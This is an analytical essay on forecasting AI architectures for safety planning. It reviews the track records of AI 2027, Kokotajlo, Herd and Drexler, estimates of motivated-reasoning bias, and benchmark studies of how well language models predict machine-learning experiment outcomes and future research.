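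mr-hire, in *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk on LessWrong, argues that for most subjects the investment is a waste. He builds detailed models only in his main field and for the most important problems he is working on. Elsewhere he learns what kinds of problem a model can take in and what kinds of solution come out, which he thinks gives 80 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the effort. If he needs more, he can hire someone, ask for advice or learn just the relevant part. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and he was deliberately playing devil's advocate.

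Ben Pace replied that learning a new field gets faster with practice. For example, a firefighter would need a long time to become a physicist, but might then do good research in biology fairly quickly. Phil Hazelden doubted that someone who knew only a field's inputs and outputs could tell whether it would help with a given problem. When Daniel Filan asked which experiments could settle the matter, mr-hire suggested observing people who solve problems well. He conceded that this would identify an effective method without proving it was the best.

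His advice works well as a division of labour. A safety team that needs one probability can get it from a specialist, and a specialist in agents' memory can take the price of chips as given without studying what determines it. But Hazelden's doubt still applies to the safety team, because someone who knew only that GPT-6 Astra "uses recurrence" could easily have concluded that it no longer reasoned in text.

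### What an architecture forecast requires

Judging a single component may take some complexity theory, a close reading of scaling experiments, and knowledge of chips and of what companies can sell. Herd says predictions about advanced AI depend on interactions among so many fields that everyone is working outside their expertise. His own preparation was unusually long, since he spent most of his 23 years in the laboratory reading and thinking about how brain systems work together, and left much of the detailed modelling to colleagues.

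Reading can't reveal what companies keep secret, so the verdict on a predicted component may rest on unconfirmed guesses even after the forecast date has passed. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 companies would keep updating the same model with more training, so that "finishes training" would be a misnomer. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same team, counts this as correct because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of one base model. According to a footnote, outsiders generally guess this, but nobody has confirmed it.

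*AI 2027* gives some idea of how much work a large forecast takes. It has five named authors, and work began in the summer of 2024, about nine months before publication. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played the companies and governments involved, and got feedback from more than 100 people.

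Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped with the forecast as a part-time volunteer from October. If the other four authors had worked full-time throughout, they would have spent three person-years on it. This is probably too high, since one of them was finishing two degrees. If each exercise took eight people four hours and each reviewer spent three hours, outsiders contributed another 1,100 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. These figures are guesses. Much of the effort went into politics, security and economics, so a forecast limited to the architecture should take considerably less work.

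Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, by himself in 2021. *AI 2027* calls it "lower-effort" but surprisingly successful. Nobody has yet shown that the larger investment in *AI 2027* produced a more accurate forecast.

### Bias towards familiar designs

The people who know most about a design have often spent years working on it, which can bias their forecasts. Herd reviews the psychology in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026). Confirmation bias favours beliefs a person already holds. One of its causes is motivated reasoning, which favours comfortable or useful beliefs. Rush admitted to something like this when he said he wanted to believe in radical inventions by small laboratories. Herd, a former brain modeller, expects AI to acquire faculties like the brain's. He may well be right, but his background would incline him to that view either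 way.

Knowledge doesn't seem to do much to stop people from judging evidence by whether it supports their side. In a 2006 study by Taber and Lodge, the people with the strongest political beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments against their own side, and used most of the extra time to find fault with them. Celniker and Ditto (2024) found that people rated a study's methods much lower when its results conflicted with their politics than when they hadn't seen the results. Forecasters could guard against this bias by judging a scaling experiment's method before they look at which design won.

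Herd estimates the total effect by multiplying eight factors that each inflate the odds a person gives to a favoured belief. Four concern the person's own thinking and four concern other people's influence.

| Stage | Own thinking | Social influence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to frame the question | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 |

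These figures are Herd's for a typical thinker, and their product is 9.01. He then reduces it because the biases don't always push in the same direction. His numbers imply the formula 1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1), which gives 6.6. A typical thinker whose evidence justifies a probability of 50 per cent would therefore arrive at 6.6/7.6, or about 87 per cent (Herd's table has 86). He estimates 58 per cent for a very careful thinker and 97 per cent for someone in an echo chamber.

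Only three figures in the table, all in the first column, come mainly from studies. Herd calls the framing factors a "pure wild guess", and he sets the social factors by assuming that other people's biases roughly double each effect. Multiplying the three study-based figures gives 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 2.34, which his adjustment reduces to 1.94. That raises a probability of 50 per cent to 66 per cent, or only to 54 per cent without the factor for selecting evidence (1.9).

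That factor is also hard to interpret. It comes from a meta-analysis in which people chose supporting material about 1.9 times as often as opposing material, and Herd treats this as multiplying the odds by 1.9. But the effect depends on how much a person reads. Suppose the available evidence is evenly balanced, and each supporting item multiplies the odds by 1.2 while each opposing item divides them by 1.2. After 10 items, a reader with this habit has seen about 3.1 more supporting items than opposing ones, so the odds are multiplied by 1.2^3.1, or about 1.8. After 30 items, they are multiplied by about 5.5. A specialist who has read hundreds of papers could be far more biased than Herd's figure suggests, or hardly biased at all if the job requires reading everything.

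If an unbiased forecaster gave hidden-vector reasoning a 15 per cent chance, an enthusiast would give it 25 per cent under the smaller correction and 54 per cent under Herd's full figure. The participants in these studies were mostly students and paid online volunteers answering simpler questions, so neither number was measured on AI researchers. Herd offers his figure as a rough estimate and invites readers to substitute their own.

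He also warns about double counting. If ten people adopt Kokotajlo's view and a survey then averages their answers, one person's judgement counts ten times. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account, so that anyone combining forecasts can use the first.

### When a forecast could serve as a blueprint

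A forecast that explains which component AI systems lack, and why it would work, might help someone build it. Herd says in his LessWrong profile that since about 2004 he has become increasingly reluctant to publish his full theories, because others might use them to speed up AI. One of these theories explains how a brain that works mostly in parallel produces one thought after another. Neurons that represent the current thought become fatigued, which lets others start firing, and the pattern of that thought influences which ones do. At first the theory was too vague to publish and didn't fit his laboratory's funding, and he later decided not to publish it at all.

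In June 2026 Herd wrote that he no longer thinks the theories would have sped up progress, because language models have eclipsed approaches closer to the brain. He then summarized them briefly. His judgment depends on his forecast that language models will stay ahead. Byrnes expects a brain-like design to overtake them, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that getting to superintelligence from a system that seems irrelevant would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

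The difference between these views matters a great deal for publication. If a published theory saves ten person-years of work, a company with 1,000 researchers on the problem finishes less than four days sooner. A group of ten people who would otherwise need 30 person-years finishes in two years instead of three. The risk of publishing is therefore greatest when the theory is correct and few people are pursuing the design, but an early warning would also be most valuable to safety researchers in that case.

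Publishing a forecast lets critics find errors, safety teams prepare, and other people check it later. *AI 2027* encouraged readers to state their disagreements publicly so that everyone could see years later who had been right, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned for alternative scenarios. Herd's approach relies on spreading his predictions before developers have to make rushed decisions. AI companies have probably already thought of the most obvious components. A popular forecast could still do harm by persuading investors or rival companies that a design is worth a race.

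Whether to publish a forecast should depend on how much detail it contains. A prediction that agents will keep lasting notes reveals almost nothing, since companies already sell agents that do so. A description of an untried learning rule, with an explanation of why it should beat current training, is much closer to a blueprint. Safety researchers usually need to know how a component would affect their methods, and a forecaster can often explain that without explaining how to build it. The forecaster could give the withheld details to a trusted third party, sealed until a set date. That would preserve the record for scoring, though critics couldn't improve the forecast before then.

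### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters can be right about a component but wrong about when it will arrive or what will come before it. The table shows these three points separately for four forecasts.

| Forecast | Claim | Component | Order or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 2019 | Advanced AI consists of many services instead of one goal-driven agent | Partly right | No date |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | In 2024, some systems write notes to themselves as they think | Right | Right date, but too pessimistic about results |
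| Herd, 2023 | Written reasoning is a step towards human-like thinking | Right | Came before useful memory and planning |
| Herd, 2023 | Scaffolds give language models memory and planning | Partly right | Slower than expected |
| *AI 2027* | By late 2025, companies keep retraining the same model | Probably right | On time |
| *AI 2027* | The leading model's weights change daily from January 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
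| *AI 2027* | The leading model reasons in hidden vectors from March 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed analyzing advanced AI by how developers produce systems and what tasks those systems perform, rather than picturing it as a mind with goals of its own. It described general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month later. Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

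Drexler's framework may have been useful, but a safety team couldn't have learned from it which network to study. The verdict also comes from Drexler himself and dates from 2023, before coding agents became widely used. Companies now sell AI as a service, and some systems divide work among several models. But a single general model does many of the tasks that separate services might have done, and customers increasingly want agents that pursue a goal over many steps, so the part of his claim about agents looks weaker now than it did in 2023.

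Herd judges his own *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) more severely. He had expected developers to build scaffolds that supply the abilities a language model lacks. Early agent programs such as AutoGPT, which called a language model repeatedly, already had vector-based memory and prompts for managing plans, but they did not quickly become useful. Herd calls the forecast largely wrong about the speed and order of developments, though right about the heavy focus on chains of thought. Developers achieved that reasoning mainly through training rather than through the scaffolds he had concentrated on.

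Because the forecast had the order wrong, a team that relied on it and started building tools to inspect agents' memories in 2023 would have waited years for useful agents to test them on. Meanwhile, reasoning models created an urgent need for chain-of-thought monitors. Herd still thinks his list of missing faculties was roughly correct, and today's coding agents keep notes, which supports him on memory.

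*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is an outside assessment of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. It sorts 35 of the forecast's claims about 2022 to 2024 as follows.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The original's total for the last row is wrong, as a commenter noticed. The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. The grader showed the first scores to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, and then changed several of them. A second set of scores from someone without that connection would make the result more reliable.

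Most of the 35 claims concern money, chips or public opinion. The grader was particularly impressed by the claim that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. One of the worst misses was the prediction that the chip shortage would ease because the industry had built many new factories.

One of Kokotajlo's few predictions about a component was that some systems would produce a "stream of consciousness" in text, with each pass of the network leaving notes for the next. He thought this would work much less well than people hoped, because the AI would get distracted and end in gibberish. He had described the mechanism of a chain of thought three years before reasoning models became dominant. His pessimism was reasonable for most of 2024, but not after OpenAI released its first reasoning models late that year. He has since said he would put less emphasis on video games,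 which he had expected to be important for training.

*Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by Alexander, lists other errors in Kokotajlo's forecasts. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

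In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The team reached the 65 per cent figure by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 measured predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative than abilities. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

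Predictions of test scores had mixed accuracy. The AI Futures Project says that progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was surprisingly slow compared with the 85 per cent it had predicted for mid-2025. On a test of computer use, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three percentage points of the August 2025 prediction in late September, and an agent built on GPT-5 beat it a few days later. The forecast also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when it was published. The AI Futures Project says this arguably makes the grade too harsh, because a mistake about the starting point can look like slow progress.

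If everything in the story happened at the 65 per cent pace, hidden-vector reasoning would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and daily weight updates around the end of 2027. But that pace is based on measured abilities and computing power, and companies might adopt a component earlier, later or never. The grading is good evidence that the authors can predict trends a few months ahead, but their most distinctive claims about architecture haven't been tested yet.

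The dates in these forecasts also change faster than their descriptions of the system. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for programming. Within three months, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings a simple extrapolation forward by 4 × log₂ 3 months, or just over six months.

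In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent count, rated 27 of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 make up 51 per cent of all the predictions and 87 per cent of the 31 with a clear verdict. The tracker also found that one ability had arrived out of order. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which the scenario expected from a more advanced model about a year later. Some dangers have thus arrived before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them, so a safety team that planned to wait for those abilities would act too late.

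### Comparison with other technology forecasts

Few studies of technology forecasts measure accuracy in directly comparable ways. Three forecasting records can be put on a common scale by giving one point for each correct claim and half a point for each partly correct one.

| Forecasts | How far ahead | Score | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 1 year | 57% | The report's own team |
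| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Up to 3 years | 67% | An outside reader |
| Isaac Asimov | 36 years on average | 41% | Arb, a research group |

The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Kokotajlo's higher score doesn't prove that he is the better forecaster, because the questions differ in difficulty. His grader rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind the prediction), and every claim marked wrong was rated at least 3. Asimov, the science fiction writer, was predicting much further ahead. None of the three scores is specifically about architectures.

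Detailed models can also fail because one number is wrong. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on the *AI 2027* grading, Alexander examines Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive. She was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had said she was least certain about this estimate. A forecaster who finds such a number should spend more time on it than on adding parts to the model.

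Wrong predictions about adoption can matter just as much. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the essay of the same name, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. Someone who believed this might have neglected safety methods for models that anyone can download and alter. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to grade leniently later.

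Failed forecasts are probably missing from all these comparisons. People went back to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario because it seemed to have come true, and OpenAI hired him after noticing it. People may never have graded similar scenarios that went wrong. If 20 people each had a 5 per cent chance of producing an impressive forecast by luck, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them would succeed. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's skill because many readers were following it before anyone knew the outcome.

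Surveys avoid part of the problem by recording everyone's answers in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey, run by AI Digest. AI Digest has since opened another for 2026. A similar survey about components would let later graders see the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones.

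## How well language models predict AI research

Producing a mechanistic forecast by hand can take person-years, so a language model that did even part of the work well would be valuable. It would need to predict at least two things. The first is the result of an experiment nobody has run, such as whether a new fixed-state layer will lower a network's loss. The second is what researchers will do next, such as whether anyone will be working on such layers in a year. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, because researchers sometimes neglect designs that would work and spend years on designs that developers never adopt.

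### Predicting an experiment's result

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested language models on pairs of methods in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The two methods in each pair had the same goal, such as making a chatbot break its rules, and the model had to predict which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The researchers took the pairs and their results from conference papers, using 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got 51.9 per cent of the test pairs right, even with a tool that searched earlier papers. After fine-tuning on the training pairs, it got 77 per cent right.

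The untrained model's score may understate its skill. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25 per cent, not 50. If GPT-4.1 had answered consistently on 80 per cent of the pairs, it would have been right on 65 per cent of those.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts on language models, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9 per cent of these pairs and the fine-tuned system on 64.4 per cent, a difference of seven pairs. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact gave 60 per cent. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so the system was compared with quick judgements rather than those of a careful forecaster, who might read for weeks.

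A further test used 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had implemented, spending about 100 hours on each. These gave 33 usable pairs of a new idea and an established method, and the system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. Always choosing the established method might also beat 50 per cent, since many new ideas fail.

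A more basic drawback for mechanistic forecasting is that the version that scored 77 per cent gives answers without reasoning. Versions trained to write out their reasoning before answering scored only 48 per cent. A forecaster could use the higher-scoring version to choose which idea to back, but not to identify which step in the argument for it would have to fail for the answer to be wrong.

By October 2026, the strongest models could predict many results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a score instead of choosing between two ideas. The researchers started from working solutions to eight old competition problems, such as recognising dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. Three language models each proposed 12 changes per problem, 288 in total, then wrote and ran the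 code. The researchers asked for improvements in half the cases and for plausible changes that would backfire in the other half. Five models then read each change and its code and predicted the new score.

The analysis covers 269 of the changes and measures each in standard deviations for its problem, so one unit is a change of typical size. R² is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the real results account for, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight line).

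| Model | R² | Right direction | Average prediction per unit of real change | Average real change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large changes. When a change really moved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster who can't identify the outliers in advance will show this pattern, however well calibrated the forecasts are. The last column, which follows from the others, gives the relationship in the opposite direction. If b is the slope when predictions are fitted to results and b′ is the slope when results are fitted to predictions, then

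b × b′ = R²

so for Opus 5.5, b′ = 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. When it predicted a change of one unit, the real change averaged only about 0.8. Its predictions were already somewhat too bold for what it knew, and scaling them all up would make them worse.

Two of the changes show what the models can and can't foresee. On the problem of predicting which online requests for a free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input for whether the giver's name was known. This improved the score by 2.75 units. Opus 5.5 had predicted a gain of 2.96, while Kimi K3 had predicted a slight loss. On the dog-breed problem, Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that discourages large weights. Both Astra and Opus 5.5 predicted that this would do harm, with Opus 5.5 predicting a loss of 1.29 units, but the score improved by one unit. Someone who knows what the data mean can work out the first result, but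 the second depends on numerical details that are hard to settle without a trial.

Accuracy on one problem was also a poor guide to accuracy on another. Astra's R² was 0.81 on one problem with tabular data and 0.02 on one about leaves. Each change was tested only once, so chance may account for some of the error.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimates how much of the prediction error is due to chance. The benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments. The model proposes experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them on one H100 chip, and the model receives the scores before proposing more. To test prediction separately, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 of these experiments from four tasks. They gave each model the task, the new experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, and asked it to predict the new score.

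They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in that run. Repeating the previous score gave an error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. To find out how low the error could go, they ran 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points. Even someone who knew each experiment's true average would have had an error of at least 0.211. The latest models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error near 0.41. That is about 43 per cent of the way from 0.561 to 0.211.

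Training on past experiments can help even a small model predict the results of new ones. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 programs that agents had written for 17 competition problems, along with each program's printed output. On 1,700 new programs for the same problems, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9 per cent of the time. The match rate was 41.1 per cent for a much larger model without this training, and 28 per cent for copying the output of the most similar program in the training data.

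The small model's lead shrank from 37 points to 11 on three problems that Ko and colleagues had left out of the training data, where it scored 53.3 per cent and the large model scored 42.1 per cent. Much of the task is also unlike research judgement, because more than half of the training programs crashed, and predicting a crash often only requires spotting a mistake in the code. The model was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, because that depends on the size of the network and the data.

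Language models can misjudge effect sizes in the opposite direction in other sciences. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which language models overestimated effects in social science experiments, so a correction that improves predictions in one field may worsen them in another.

### Predicting what researchers will do next

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. In one task, a model takes the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a future paper and generates the future paper's title and abstract. Another model scores the similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and a version that could search the earlier literature averaged 5.86. For comparison, a copy of one of the influential papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31.

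In the best example, six earlier papers covered questions that a language model can't answer and how models represent truth internally. GPT-5 with search proposed finding a direction in a model's internal numbers that marks a question as unanswerable. The proposal was very close to what the researchers had done, and it scored 9.

A real forecaster wouldn't know which earlier papers to start from. Ajith and colleagues tested this step separately by giving models a team of researchers and asking which earlier papers would most influence the team's next one. If three papers turned out to be influential, the score is the share of them that appear in the model's first three guesses. The best methods scored 6 to 7 per cent. That is far better than guessing at random among hundreds of thousands of papers, but it shows that the task with the respectable score gave models information they are bad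 at predicting.

The benchmark also asks how each of 202 topics' share of papers will change from year to year. The researchers tried only simple statistical rules on this task. The best rule used the past success of a topic's authors and had an R² of 0.17. Extending each topic's recent trend in a straight line did almost as well, at 0.15.

They then combined the steps to simulate a year of research, starting on 1 October 2024. For each simulated day, software drew the number of new papers, assembled a team of authors for each and chose the earlier work that would influence it. GPT-5 wrote the titles and abstracts, and later simulated papers could build on them. The researchers repeated the simulation six times and compared samples of the simulated papers with real papers from the same months.

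The simulated papers were consistently less diverse than the real ones, and they became less novel as the year went on. This decline largely disappeared when they were compared only with papers from before the simulation, so GPT-5 was repeating its own earlier ideas rather than drifting back towards old work. The simulated teams and their chosen influences were more varied than the real ones, so the sameness arose mainly when GPT-5 wrote the ideas. Anyone using such a simulation to list possible future architectures would get many versions of a few designs and might conclude that the field was converging on them.

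*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to mechanistic forecasting, because some of its questions ask which mechanism will solve a problem. It covers 4,760 advances in eight fields from January 2024 to March 2026, with up to four kinds of question about each.

One of the advances concerns opioid painkillers. Morphine and fentanyl relieve pain by activating a receptor on nerve cells, but they can also slow breathing dangerously. The receptor acts through a G protein, which switches on when it lets go of a molecule called GDP and binds a similar one, GTP, in its place. This exchange can also run backwards. The question asks which approach is most likely to strengthen pain relief by December 2025 without worse effects on breathing and the heart:

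- a drug that favours receptor states in which the G protein releases GTP over those in which it binds GTP
- a drug that activates the receptor but passes a weaker signal on to the cell
- a drug that steers the signal away from the G protein and towards another protein, beta-arrestin
- a drug that makes the cell draw its receptors inside, which would cut the side effects short

GPT-5.4 chose the weaker signal, reasoning that the evidence up to 2025 counted against the beta-arrestin approach and that drawing the receptors into the cell had not reliably separated pain relief from slowed breathing. The correct answer was the first option. GPT-5.4 had good reasons to rule out two options, but it then relied on past work to choose between the other two and picked the wrong one.

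Forecasts of this advance were no more accurate in the other formats. When GPT-5.4 was given a description of the result and asked whether anyone would achieve it by December 2025, it predicted that no one would, because such a specific finding seemed unlikely. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029, nearly four years after the actual date of December 2025.

Across all the advances that came after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On yes-or-no questions it got 49.1 per cent right, below the 57 per cent it would have scored by always answering no. Another model rated its proposed solutions 5.04 out of 10 overall and 3.3 for "alignment". Wu and colleagues' scoring rules define alignment as how directly a proposal addresses the stated problem. They interpret the low alignment score as a poor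 match with the method researchers later used, but the score may not measure that match.

Scores also varied by field. Averaged over the six models, the share of correct mechanisms was 53 per cent in AI, compared with 65 per cent in environmental science and 48 per cent in chemistry. Dates were easier to predict in AI than in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine.

The format makes the task easier than real forecasting because the model chooses from a list that already contains the right mechanism, whereas a forecaster has to write the list first. If a forecaster's list contained the right mechanism 60 per cent of the time and a model then chose correctly 79 per cent of the time, both steps would succeed 47 per cent of the time. The format also requires a single right answer. A question in 2024 about how developers would reduce the memory needed for long texts would have had more than one,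 because fixed states and sliding-window attention save almost the same amount and both appeared in released models.

In the same study, people did better than GPT-4o at predicting 100 AI advances from the same background documents. They chose the right mechanism 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4o, and got 73 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5 per cent. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, and GPT-5.4 was much better at choosing mechanisms overall. The participants also answered after the advances had happened. Although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised, news they only half remembered could still have helped them.

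### How answers leak into tests on the past

Most of these tests are backtests, in which a model predicts past events as if they were still in the future. Backtests give results immediately, but the answer may be in the model's training data, in its search results or implied by the question.

| Study | Main guard against leaks | What could still help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | At least one idea in each test pair dates from after the model's training data, and searches return only older papers | Papers usually report that the newer idea won |
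| Bansal and colleagues | New experiments | Old competitions with public solutions |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | New experiments on unpublished tasks | Probably little, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
| Ko and colleagues | No copies or near copies of test programs in the training data | The same 17 problems in training and testing |
| Ajith and colleagues | Records as they stood before each paper appeared | The future paper's own influences |
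| Wu and colleagues | Events from after each model's training data, with new names removed | Wording of the options |

Some of the researchers checked how much the leaks mattered. Wen and colleagues compared pairs in which the newer idea won with pairs in which it lost, and found the system about equally accurate on both. In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism only 3.8 percentage points less often for events after its training data ended than for earlier ones. Remembering the answer therefore seems to explain little of its success. Another check would be to show a model only the four options, without the problem. If it still chose well, it would be relying on clues in the options.

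Date limits can't correct for how a test's events were chosen. Wu and colleagues found that all six models predicted dates that were too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. But every advance in their collection had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of a group of advances an equal chance of arriving at any time in the next four years. If a test includes only the advances that arrive in the first year, the forecasts will look about 18 months too late on average. This selection effect probably explains some of the lateness Wu and colleagues measured.

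The same problem would affect a backtest about architectures. Suppose someone in 2026 asks a model trained on data up to early 2024 whether developers would adopt layers like Gated DeltaNet. That person thinks of the component because developers did adopt it, so a model that answered yes to every such question would score well. A fair backtest would draw its questions from a list of every substitute for attention that researchers had proposed by early 2024, most of which developers didn't adopt.

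### Why large effects matter most for architecture

The experiments in these studies are tiny compared with the training of a leading model. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, and Jaffe and Sherburn allowed 40 hours on one chip. No test measures whether a model can predict results at a size larger than anyone has tried, although the ranking of designs can change with size. The forecasts in the studies of research directions cover less than two and a half years, and only about seven months for GPT-5.4. These studies also measure papers and published advances rather than the designs companies adopt.

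Some of the ability should still carry over, because much of an architecture forecast involves judging small claims, such as whether an ablation result is plausible or which of several published changes is likely to help. Opus 5.5 already seems good enough to help with these. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea it ranks highest would improve on the average idea by about 70 per cent as much as the best available idea would. But an architecture forecaster would usually have no code to show it, and the three strongest models did worse when they saw only a description of the idea.

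An architecture forecast depends mostly on the few unusually large changes. Most replacements of a transformer's parts since 2017 made little difference to safety plans, but the switch from recurrent networks to transformers made a large difference, and so would a switch to reasoning in hidden vectors. A language model's errors on twenty small changes may roughly cancel out, but if it predicts a modest effect for the one change that matters, it will forecast that present designs will last, and a safety team will keep building tools for them.

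To illustrate how often this could happen, suppose 100 candidate components include two with an effect of three units, while the effects of the other 98 vary like those of the changes in Bansal and colleagues' study. Suppose also that a model predicts the effects as accurately as Opus 5.5 did and that its errors follow a bell curve.

| The model flags a component if it predicts at least | Large effects flagged, out of 2 | Others flagged, out of 98 |
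|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 unit | 1.8 | 12.3 |

With the strict rule, the model misses at least one of the two important components about 85 per cent of the time. The looser rule usually includes both, but a person then has to investigate about 14 components to find them. A model of this quality would be useful for narrowing 100 candidates to 14, but much less useful for identifying the one that will change the field.

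These figures are optimistic because small experiments can also understate a large effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the required accuracy rose. Nobody has tested whether Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61 applies to such ratios on a logarithmic scale. If it does, the model's average prediction for a 7.9-fold advantage would be 7.9^0.61, or about 3.5-fold. A forecaster who took that as the final figure would underestimate the 29-fold advantage by a factor of about eight.

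Scaling up the predictions wouldn't fix this, because when the models predict large effects, those predictions are already too large on average. It would be better to ask for a range, including the chance that the effect is very large, and to score those probabilities over many questions. Bansal and colleagues asked for only one number, so their results don't show whether Opus 5.5 could have identified its most uncertain predictions. Ko and colleagues' model could to some extent, since its predictions were more often right when its confidence was higher.

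### Whether rapid improvement will close the gap

These results are likely to become outdated quickly. The strongest evidence comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, which compares models with 24 human experts by how much computing time each needs to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert attempt on each task, a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. At the recent rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

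Better methods could improve these predictions. In Bansal and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 with little reasoning to 0.49 with the most. In 2025, fine-tuning on past results raised GPT-4.1's score from about 52 to 77 per cent. Neither of the October 2026 studies of leading models fine-tuned them in this way, so a current model trained on past experiments might score considerably higher than any reported here.

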